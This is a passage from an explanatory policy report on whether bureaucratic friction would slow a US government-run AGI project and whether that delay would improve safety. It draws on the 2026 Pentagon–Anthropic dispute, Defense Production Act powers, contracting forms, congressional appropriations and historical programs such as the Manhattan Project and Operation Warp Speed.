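# Would bureaucracy slow a government-run AGI project, and would the delay make it safer?

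## The proposal for a government-run AGI project and the expectation that it would be slow

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defined it more loosely on his blog as "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields", as quoted in Mammoth Times' *AI will help lower prices, but could be used by authoritarian governments*. A system could meet Altman's definition well before it met the stricter one, so two people who disagree about how long a project would take may just be using different definitions.

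Private companies do most of the work towards AGI in the United States, but some people expect the federal government to take over that work or direct it closely. A government-run AGI project is an effort to build AGI in which a state sets the goals, funding and pace, whether the researchers are civil servants, work for a university under contract, or stay on a company's payroll. The definition excludes governments that only buy AI. In May 2026, for example, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Those agreements make the Pentagon a customer of the companies without putting it in charge of their research.

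State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Bureaucratic friction reduces this capacity. It is the time and effort that people lose to rules and approvals that were not written to slow AI. An AGI project would face this friction if an agency had to invite competing bids before signing a contract, or if a new engineer had to wait for a background check. A law requiring developers to hold back a model until it passed a safety test would not count as bureaucratic friction, because the law would be meant to cause that delay.

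### Where the proposal comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024 with his long essay *Situational Awareness*. It is the best-known forecast of a government-run AGI project, and he expected the project to move fast. He was predicting such a project more than advocating it. He argued that AI spending, computing power and the efficiency of AI methods would all grow many times over, enough to produce AGI. Because AGI would become essential to military competition, the national security agencies would step in, whatever the companies preferred. He predicted that somewhere between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built in record time. He did not think the researchers had to become government employees, and he compared the likely arrangement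 to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

Some critics accept Aschenbrenner's premises about investment and capability but reject his conclusion. They point out that every modern army needs electricity, steel and computing, yet private firms mostly own and run those industries. A bomber depends on an open industrial base, and only the last few steps of its production are secret. These critics see nuclear weapons as the exception, because the state oversaw nearly the whole production chain. Which pattern AGI would follow depends on how much work lies between a trained model and its military use. If a model needs a lot of extra tooling and secret data before an army can use it, the state can guard those and leave the model to the companies. This objection concerns whether a government would start a project at all and doesn't address how fast one would go.

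In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on the security side of trade with China, formally recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI ahead of China. It also asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts for the program with AI, cloud and data-center companies. People usually cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, as proof that the American government can move quickly when it wants to. The request for special contracting authority suggests that the Commission did not expect the ordinary rules to allow that speed.

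### The debate in 2026

A contract dispute revived the subject in February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to obtain an unrestricted version of Claude by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept and prioritize defense contracts. The Biden administration had used the same law in 2023 to make AI companies hand over safety information. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) observed that forcing a company to supply a product comes closer to nationalization than that. Kahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that the Pentagon ultimately blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" and signed a deal with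 OpenAI within hours.

Sam Altman took questions on X about OpenAI's new Pentagon deal on Saturday 28 February. He wrote that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project"; Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes the full remark. He added that nationalization did not look likely "on the current trajectory" and that he wanted a close partnership between governments and AI companies, which Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* also reports. This carries little weight as a proposal, since Altman backed away from it almost at once. In the same session, Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, was asked whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI if it built one. She said no, because OpenAI controls which models it deploys.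 The chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts, was more pessimistic about how long such independence could last. He warned that companies that took away white-collar jobs and also fell out with the military would see their technology nationalized.

The fullest arguments for nationalization came later in the year, from writers who care more about who owns AI than about how soon AGI arrives. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want the government to take over the two companies if investors abandon them. They would split each company in two. Something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, would do the research, and public bodies would run the data centers like water or power utilities. Researchers would earn civil-service pay, and those who disliked it could leave. The cost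 of training runs would have to be justified to the public. Schneier and Sanders call the pursuit of AGI "fanciful" and "anti-social" and would have the new agencies make AI useful instead. Their plan is full nationalization, but it would not create a government-run AGI project, and it would probably slow the two companies' progress towards AGI a good deal, as intended.

Ackerman (2026), a journalist who covers national security, goes further on ownership in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without paying their owners. Some readers had mistaken an earlier version of his column for a bailout plan, and one pointed him to the large sums that France paid to industry when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. Ackerman sees the issue as one of sovereignty. He argues that a handful of very rich men control what he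 calls a weapon of mass destruction, and that the public should take it from them. In making this argument, he hardly considers how well a federal agency would manage the research.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. By June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for public ownership of half of each large AI company, and press reports had described early talks between administration officials and companies about federal shareholdings. Thierer argues that markets find out which ideas work by letting many firms try, and that both kinds of nationalization would cut this search short because officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to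 support. This is a reason to expect slowness that has little to do with paperwork. Even a state laboratory that hired in a day and bought computers in a week would have one management choosing among research directions. The soft forms also fit the definition of a government-run project poorly, since a government can own shares in a company without setting its goals or pace.

The economist Tyler Cowen has also argued against nationalization, partly on grounds of talent. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom would instead leave the work to one or more corporations, encourage people in many countries to hold shares in them, and have a government define the framework for responsible development. He also wants to reduce the risk of expropriation, the step Ackerman recommends.

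### What the Super Intelligence Force does

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI. A month earlier he had said he would model it on the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term, but his announcement, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), describes something more modest. The Force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI, and the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Its leaders are four serving officials: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management,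 the federal human-resources agency. The Force will not build AI, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* (2026) states that it will not operate as a research laboratory or a technology company.

Its work so far fits that description. The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members agreed to commission a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar trouble. On 3 December members of the Force met six companies that had signed the White House accord, a September 2026 pledge on internal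 controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

Eleven days from announcement to charter is quick, but it is poor evidence of how fast an AGI project would move. A committee of sitting officials can meet without a large new budget, a recruitment drive or a data center.

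Two other federal efforts could also be mistaken for a government AGI project. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it organizes investigations and lawsuits and acts as the department's contact with the Force. The Genesis Mission, which Trump established by executive order in November 2025, is closer to research. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* explains that the mission is meant to speed up scientific discovery by using AI, so creating AGI is not its aim. As of December 2026, the United States has no publicly known government-run AGI project, so any estimate of how slow one would be has to be based on federal agencies' record with other work.

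### Two claims that people run together

People who say a government-run AGI project would be slow are often also thinking about whether slowness would be good or bad. The claim about speed is that the project would reach a given level of ability later than private companies would have. The claim about safety is that this delay would make a catastrophe less likely.

In the public debate, the claim that a government-run project would be slow comes mostly from opponents of nationalization, who see the slowness as a drawback. Thierer worries about American competitiveness. An anonymous comment under the Slashdot item gives the popular version of the argument, that a federal project would be "mired in bureaucracy and incompetence" and companies in other countries would gain an edge. The comment is evidence only that people think this way, but it illustrates how easily they conclude that a slower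 project would be worse. Someone who worries mainly about dangerous AI could as easily conclude from the same premise that it would be safer.

Bureaucracy might not slow the project, and delay might not make it safer. A project could be slow and no safer if its engineers spent the lost months waiting for computers and did no extra work on safety, or if a less careful developer overtook them. Even if every extra month did lower the danger, a president who waived the purchasing rules and paid market salaries might eliminate the delay and, with it, the safety benefit.

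A state project could also be safer for reasons unrelated to bureaucratic delay. The forum post *Should we nationalize AI development* argues that a nationalized project could spend relatively more of its time on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match what its makers intend, and less on making the system more capable. A project could do this at any speed. A reply to the post points out that the state might bring far more money, since the federal government spends about $6 trillion a year, compared with $0.2 trillion at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Most federal spending is already committed, so the comparison overstates what a project could draw on. But a well-funded project could still outpace the companies despite its bureaucracy, which the reply considers a danger.

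Any bureaucratic delay would affect only the government's project, while the danger, if there is one, comes from the most advanced AI anywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that the government takes over the leading developer, which is six months ahead of the next, and bureaucracy delays the project by twelve months. If nothing delays the second developer, it reaches a given level of capability six months later than the leader would have, and six months before the government does. The most advanced AI in the world then arrives only six months late, and a developer outside the government project has it. If the government took over both developers, the delay would depend on how far behind the third developer was.

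### The tasks a project would face

How much friction a project would meet depends on its tasks, which come in a rough order. The government would first have to choose a legal form. It could buy the companies, hire them, compel them or set up its own laboratory, and the choice would determine which federal rules apply to much of what follows. It would then need money, most of it from Congress, and computers on a scale that only a few companies now own. Next it would need researchers, who can earn far more at those companies than the civil-service pay that Schneier and Sanders have in mind. Many of the people it hired would need secure buildings to work in and security clearances, which permit them to see classified information after a background investigation. Finally, the staff would have to write the software, and officials would have to approve it before it could run on a federal system.

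## Choosing a legal form and deciding which rules apply

The government would have at least four ways to set up a project. It could create a new federal agency and staff it with civil servants. It could own a laboratory and hire a university or company to run it, as the Energy Department does at Los Alamos. The staff of such a laboratory work for the operator and are not civil servants. The government could leave researchers at the existing AI companies and direct their work through contracts, using the Defense Production Act if companies refused. Or it could buy shares in the companies and steer them as an owner.

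Each legal form is subject to a different set of federal rules. The ordinary contracting rules mostly require agencies to invite competing bids and treat bidders alike. Appropriations are sums that Congress grants, usually a year at a time.

| Legal form | Ordinary contracting rules | Federal pay limits | Security clearances | Yearly appropriations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New federal agency | Apply to everything the agency buys, unless Congress exempts it | Apply, unless Congress creates a separate pay scale | Needed for classified work; other staff still need a background check | Pay for nearly everything |
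| Contractor-operated laboratory | Apply to the government's contract with the operator, which then buys under its own approved procedures | Do not apply, but the government limits how much of a salary it will reimburse | Needed for classified work | Pay for nearly everything |
| Existing companies, under contract or the Defense Production Act | Apply to the contract, unless the agency uses an "other transaction"; mostly do not apply to what the company buys | Do not apply, though the limit on reimbursement can | Needed for classified work | Cover the government's payments; the company can add private money |
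| Government equity stake | Do not apply | Do not apply, unless Congress makes them a condition | Needed only if the company takes on classified work | Cover the purchase of the shares |

The project's legal form would largely determine how long it waited for another data center full of chips. A federal agency would have to write a specification, invite bids and wait for Congress to appropriate the money before signing a contract, and it might have to defend its choice against a protest from a losing bidder. The operator of a government laboratory could skip some of those steps but would wait for the same money. A company under government contract, or one in which the government held shares, could go back to its last supplier and borrow to pay the bill.

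Hiring rules also depend on the employer, since federal pay scales apply to agencies and not to companies. Clearance requirements depend on the information a person sees. If officials classified the project's models and methods, company researchers would need clearances just as civil servants would. Leaving the work with companies therefore removes much of the friction in purchasing and pay, but removes it in clearances only if officials also keep most of the work unclassified.

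Congress can change any entry in the table, but an exemption does not guarantee speed. In 1995 it exempted the Federal Aviation Administration from most federal procurement law. The agency's new computer system for tracking high-altitude flights was due in 2010 but did not reach its last control center until 2015, largely because of software problems. Exemptions can also weaken over time. A commission that Congress created to review the national laboratories reported in 2015 that the Energy Department had drifted into telling the laboratories' operators how to work as well as what to achieve.

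Taking an equity stake in a company seems to impose the fewest government rules, though Congress can attach conditions to public money. In August 2025 the government took about a tenth of Intel, the chipmaker, mostly by converting grants it had already promised, and Intel went on buying and hiring as before. After the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, a Treasury official set the pay of top executives at the companies that had received the largest rescues, and capped most of their cash salaries at $500,000. A minority stake also gives the government little say over research. If the government bought enough shares to set research priorities, it would bring some of an agency's practices with it.

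### Other transactions

Agencies can lawfully avoid most of the ordinary contracting rules by using a type of federal agreement called an other transaction. The name comes from the 1958 law that created NASA, which let the agency enter into contracts, leases, cooperative agreements "or other transactions". Congress later gave the Pentagon a similar power. The Pentagon can use it for a prototype if a company that does little traditional defense work plays a significant part, if private parties pay at least a third of the cost, or if a senior official finds exceptional circumstances. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to production without a new competition.

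AI companies easily meet these conditions. OpenAI's first large Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million in June 2025, was an other transaction for prototypes. An AGI project could probably use the same route at a much larger scale, with senior approval. The government would still be spending appropriated money, and a company would have to be willing to sign the agreement.

That last condition is the weakness of contracting. Of the legal forms that give the government a say in the research, contracting creates the least friction but leaves the company with the most control. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin holds only if the AI companies are willing suppliers. If a company disliked the terms, the government would need some other power over it, and the obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act.

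### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Act dates from 1950, the first year of the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles that remain in force. Title I lets the president compel and prioritize contracts. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production of essential goods. Title VII covers voluntary agreements with industry and a reserve of business executives whom the government can call into service. An AGI project could use all three. For example, it might use Title I to get chips and electrical transformers ahead of other buyers, and a voluntary agreement under Title VII to let rival laboratories share research with some protection from antitrust law.

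The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the powers in Title I differ greatly in strength. Agencies regularly use the power to have their orders filled first, including orders for software and computing services, and nobody seriously disputes it. Forcing a company to accept a new contract, or allocating goods and services across the economy, is a larger step with little precedent. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and has hardly used it since.

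For a project meant to be the only one, allocation would be the most important power. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government could use the Act to claim so much computing power that no company outside the project could train a frontier model. This would resemble nationalization without a change of ownership. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes among its open research questions how a national project would bring in other developers, at home and abroad.

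Even if the Act is read generously, its power to set priorities expressly excludes contracts of employment. A president might therefore oblige a company to take on the project, but could not use that power to make its researchers stay. This gap matters because an AI company depends on its researchers much more than a steel mill depends on its managers.

The Act is also a poor source of money on this scale. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress must pass a law to authorize purchases and subsidies under one main section of Title III once they exceed $50 million for a given industrial shortfall, although the president can waive some of the requirements in an emergency. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for all uses of the Act since fiscal year 2020. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar computing cluster would cost more than seventy times that amount.

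The Defense Production Act's powers also keep expiring. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two recent lapses, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and the other in October and November 2025. Congress then moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law, which the president signed in early September, extended the Act again, but only until the stopgap itself ends, on 11 December at the latest. The stopgap also bars the Pentagon from using its money to start new programs or sign multiyear contracts, with some exceptions, according to *Division A*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the law. So a Pentagon AGI project proposed that autumn would generally have needed a special exception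 or a full-year budget to begin. On 30 November, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that lawmakers had no agreed plan for what would follow and that another stopgap looked inevitable.

A bill before Congress would extend the Act to 2031 but narrow Title I. The president could then use the priority power only after declaring a national emergency or natural disaster, or during a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. Presidents declare national emergencies often, so the new condition might delay an AGI project only by the time it takes to sign a declaration. But it would give a company one more point to argue in court.

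### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of these powers on an AI developer. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The order conflicted with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had accepted in Anthropic's contract. Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday to agree. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials at the meeting threatened to use the Act and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

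Rozenshtein, writing the next day, thought the legal answer depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, the government could argue that it was asking for an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. This matters because the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thought the question was close but leaned somewhat towards the government because the allocation power is broad.

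The Pentagon might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove built-in limits. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and forcing a company to make one would raise free-speech questions that no court has settled. The government would have one good textual argument, because the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. But the Supreme Court has been reluctant to find sweeping powers in ambiguous laws.

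A compelled AGI project would go further than either demand. The government would be ordering a company to develop, perhaps over several years, a system that nobody has yet built. The definition of services offers some support for such an order, but Rozenshtein's general point is that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to an existing product. Because refusal is a crime, the company would probably obey under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. A compelled project might therefore start quickly but stop again the same week.

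Officials never tested the theory. Lawfare reported that by the Friday deadline the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act, in favor of the supply-chain label and a government-wide ban. The label lets the government stop its contractors from using a company's products. In March the government applied it to Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

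The rulings so far conflict. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation, finding that it went beyond the statute and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns the company's actions, not its motives. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defense work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

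Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive, which is a small number to forecast from.

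The Pentagon threatened a company with a Korean War statute over this dispute, but nine months later it was removing Claude from its systems instead of running an unrestricted version. Its loss was limited because other suppliers were available. Rozenshtein noted at the time that other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work. A customer can change suppliers, but a project that needed one particular company's research team could not replace it without losing some of the lead the project was trying to take over.

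The appeals court's reasoning might also push officials towards a slower legal form. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery. The judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Any outside developer has that kind of influence over a model it trains. Officials who took this worry seriously would have a reason to train models in a government-owned laboratory, where more federal rules apply.

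### The Manhattan Project

People who doubt that bureaucracy would slow an AGI project much reply that governments waive the rules when they care enough. Their favorite example is the Manhattan Project, which supports them in many respects. On 17 September 1942 the Army put the project under Leslie Groves, an engineer who had been overseeing construction of the Pentagon. The project tested the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert 34 months later, on 16 July 1945. By the end of that year it had cost about $2 billion.

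Groves writes in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that in his first days on the project he approved the purchase of a large site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which others had put off. He then visited the official who controlled wartime production priorities and asked for the highest rating. The official refused until Groves said he would advise the president to abandon the project for lack of cooperation. The rating let the project take scarce materials ahead of almost everyone else, much as a Title I order would today.

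The legal form also helped. Most of the scientists were not civil servants. The University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide operated uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The Army kept its own staff for direction, construction and security.

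In December 1941, days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed a law that let the president authorize war contracts without regard to the usual contract laws. The War Department hid the atomic bomb's budget inside larger sums, and very few members of Congress knew what they were funding. A modern project would have less legal freedom. A 1958 law preserves part of that contracting power, but it does not let agencies skip competitive bidding where other laws require it. The Manhattan Project also came before the main statutes that companies and citizens now use to challenge agency decisions and demand environmental reviews.

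Groves could set aside a security rule on his own authority, and he did so for the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. He had chosen Oppenheimer to lead Los Alamos despite Oppenheimer's past ties to communists, and Groves's own security officers held up the clearance. On 20 July 1943, when the laboratory had already been working for several months, Groves sent a letter ordering them to clear Oppenheimer without delay, regardless of what information they had about him, because he was essential.

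Yet the same project also created friction. Groves insisted that people know only what they needed for their own task. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, complained that this slowed the work, because scientists who each held part of an answer could not put the parts together. In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described young technicians who did calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. Some of the gain came from better methods, but Feynman thought the technicians had invented those methods because they understood the purpose of the work.

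Groves disagreed. He believed that keeping people to their own tasks made the whole project more efficient by stopping them from working on other people's problems. Feynman's figures suggest otherwise, at least for that group, though nobody can rerun the project to settle the matter. The disagreement points to a weakness in the claim about waivers, because the urgency that led officials to relax the rules on purchasing also led them to tighten the rules on secrecy. Both would probably happen in an AGI project, since a government that thought AGI important enough to build would also want to keep it secret.

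Counting from Groves's appointment also makes the project look faster than it was, because it leaves out the years spent convincing American officials, who waived the rules once they were convinced. President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to him about the danger of a German bomb. The committee's first grant was $6,000. Almost three years of committees and small research contracts passed before Groves took over, about half the time between the president's first decision and the test.

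### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, shows that a government can still move fast under modern law. The administration announced it on 15 May 2020 with almost $10 billion from Congress. Vaccines had usually taken years, but the Food and Drug Administration authorized the first Covid-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December, less than seven months after the announcement. It authorized Moderna's a week later.

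The government directed the program, and private companies did nearly all the technical work. Some of the largest agreements were other transactions. In July 2020, Pfizer agreed to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion under one that treated large-scale manufacturing as a prototype. Critics objected that such agreements could omit some of the public's usual rights over inventions made with federal money. Officials also used the Defense Production Act to put vaccine contracts ahead of other orders, and paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, even though the government would have had to throw away the doses of any vaccine that failed.

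Officials waived much less on the safety side. Moderna tested its vaccine on about 30,000 volunteers and Pfizer on about 44,000, and the regulator wanted a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose before it would authorize either. The program saved time mainly by overlapping steps that companies normally run one after another. This is an encouraging precedent for AGI because officials distinguished bureaucratic friction from a useful delay and cut the friction.

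Warp Speed originally aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The seven-month figure also leaves out earlier work. Moderna and government scientists had started on their vaccine in January 2020, after years of research on related viruses, and Pfizer developed its vaccine without federal research money. Warp Speed bought and scaled up a technology that was nearly ready. One of the main disagreements among forecasters is whether AGI is at a similar stage.

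### Two state AI programs that missed their aims

Governments have run large AI programs as well as the bomb and vaccine projects. Two of the best-known AI programs fell well short of their aims.

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to develop a new kind of computer that would reason by logic, draw on large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The government spent roughly $400 million. The project built working parallel computers and a programming language for them, and trained many researchers, but it never produced machines that could converse and reason as promised. Japanese companies found little in it to sell, and in 1992 the ministry gave the software away.

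Bureaucratic friction had little to do with that outcome. The project's central institute opened within months, with about forty mostly young researchers on loan from computer makers and national laboratories, and its director had considerable freedom. The problem was that the planners had chosen logic programming on specialized hardware, and ordinary processors improved so quickly that the special machines lost their advantage before they were finished. The ten-year plan made it hard to change direction. The case illustrates Thierer's objection to nationalization, that a single management may choose the wrong path, and waiving purchasing rules would not have helped.

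The United States answered with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 1983 to 1993 at a cost of about $1 billion. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle, all based on new chips, new computer designs and advances in machine intelligence. The program helped produce faster parallel computers and better speech recognition, and its vehicle drove itself along a test road near Denver. The program did not produce the general machine intelligence that the plan had described.

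*Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, traces much of the program's trouble to coordination. The applications needed the chips, computers and software to mature together, but they didn't. Leadership also changed several times, and one director in the late 1980s cut AI work sharply because he doubted that the field's results justified its funding. DARPA is one of the least bureaucratic parts of the federal government, with small offices and program managers who have wide discretion, so the ordinary rules deserve at most a modest share of the blame. Unstable management deserves more, and is arguably also a drawback of state control, since budgets and directors change with politics. The largest cause was that nobody in the 1980s knew how to build what the program had promised.

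An AGI project today would start from a better position than the projects of the 1980s, because companies already have systems that converse and write software, and they know which investments have improved them. The technical failures of those earlier projects are therefore weak evidence about whether AGI is possible now. Their management problems, a fixed plan in Japan and shifting priorities in the United States, could still recur in a project with plenty of chips.

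### Why the famous successes mislead

The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed became famous because they worked. Suppose governments relaxed the rules for twenty urgent projects and five of them finished quickly. A list of celebrated fast projects would include those five but omit the other fifteen, so relaxing the rules would look reliable even though three-quarters of the projects had failed.

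Even a high-priority government project can lose political support before it is finished. In 1980, after two oil shocks, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation with billions of dollars and a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Oil prices then fell, political support faded, and Congress closed the corporation in 1986 with production far below the target.

That example shows the circularity in the claim that governments waive rules when they care enough. If waiving the rules is the only sign that officials cared enough, no case could count against the claim. Testing it requires a separate measure of concern, such as money or a president's public commitment. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation began as a high priority by those measures and still failed. In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon also wanted something badly enough to issue an ultimatum within the week, and then chose a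 legal tool that could exclude the company but not make it cooperate.

Besides relaxed rules, the fast cases shared several other features. Each pursued an easily recognized result, either a bomb that exploded or a vaccine that protected people in a trial. The basic science was largely in place before the large sums arrived. Officials also funded rival approaches at the same time. Groves backed several ways of making bomb fuel, and when one bomb design failed in 1944, Los Alamos turned to another. Warp Speed supported several types of vaccine. This answers part of Thierer's objection, since a state project can search widely if it has enough money and its leaders are willing to waste some. In both cases, existing companies and universities did most of the work, while a small group of officials had the authority to settle disputes quickly.

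An AGI project could copy some of these features by leaving the work with companies, using other transactions and giving one official broad authority. A clear endpoint would be harder to set, because Altman's definition of AGI and the stricter one could be met years apart. Officials who cannot agree on when the project is finished will find it harder to justify waivers year after year. Waivers also cannot provide the money the project would need from Congress.

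## Funding the project and buying computing power

A technology company's board can approve the purchase of a data center in one meeting, but a federal agency must first get the money from Congress. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials from committing funds before Congress appropriates them, and a willful violation is a crime.

### Getting the money from Congress

The Pentagon starts planning each budget about two years before the money arrives. The president's request is due in early February and the fiscal year begins on 1 October, which leaves Congress eight months. If a president approved an AGI project in March 2027, just after the deadline for the next year's request, the project would get its first money in October 2028, nineteen months later, unless the White House amended that request.

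Planning so far ahead works poorly for AI computing, because chipmakers replace their best products about once a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has criticized the same practice in weapons programs. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Pentagon has to secure long-term funding before it fully understands what a program needs. Leading companies instead review a product's plan at least every six months and hold back most of the money until they have shown that a basic design works.

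Congress usually misses the October deadline for its annual spending bills and passes a stopgap law that mostly continues the previous year's spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* reports that stopgaps have lasted an average of 118 days before Congress finished the year's bills. The Pentagon has worked under them in 37 of the last 49 fiscal years, according to a corrected count by GAO (2026). Recent waits have often been longer than average. The National Guard's association, NGAUS, cites GAO figures showing that stopgaps covered nearly half the year in seven of the fifteen years to fiscal 2025.

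A stopgap generally bars new programs, as the current one does. In September 2026, the Space Force's new programs were on hold until December, according to *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding* (Williams, 2026). They may have to wait longer. By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve spending bills and the Senate had passed none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin. A week later, Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office was preparing for a stopgap that would last until 31 March. If Congress passes it, new programs without a special exception will be unable to start in the first half of the fiscal year.

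Even after Congress appropriates money, an agency has to wait for the budget office to release it, as Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* points out. If Congress passes neither a budget nor a stopgap, much of the agency's work stops. The Department of Homeland Security went 75 days without its regular funding between February and April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps*.

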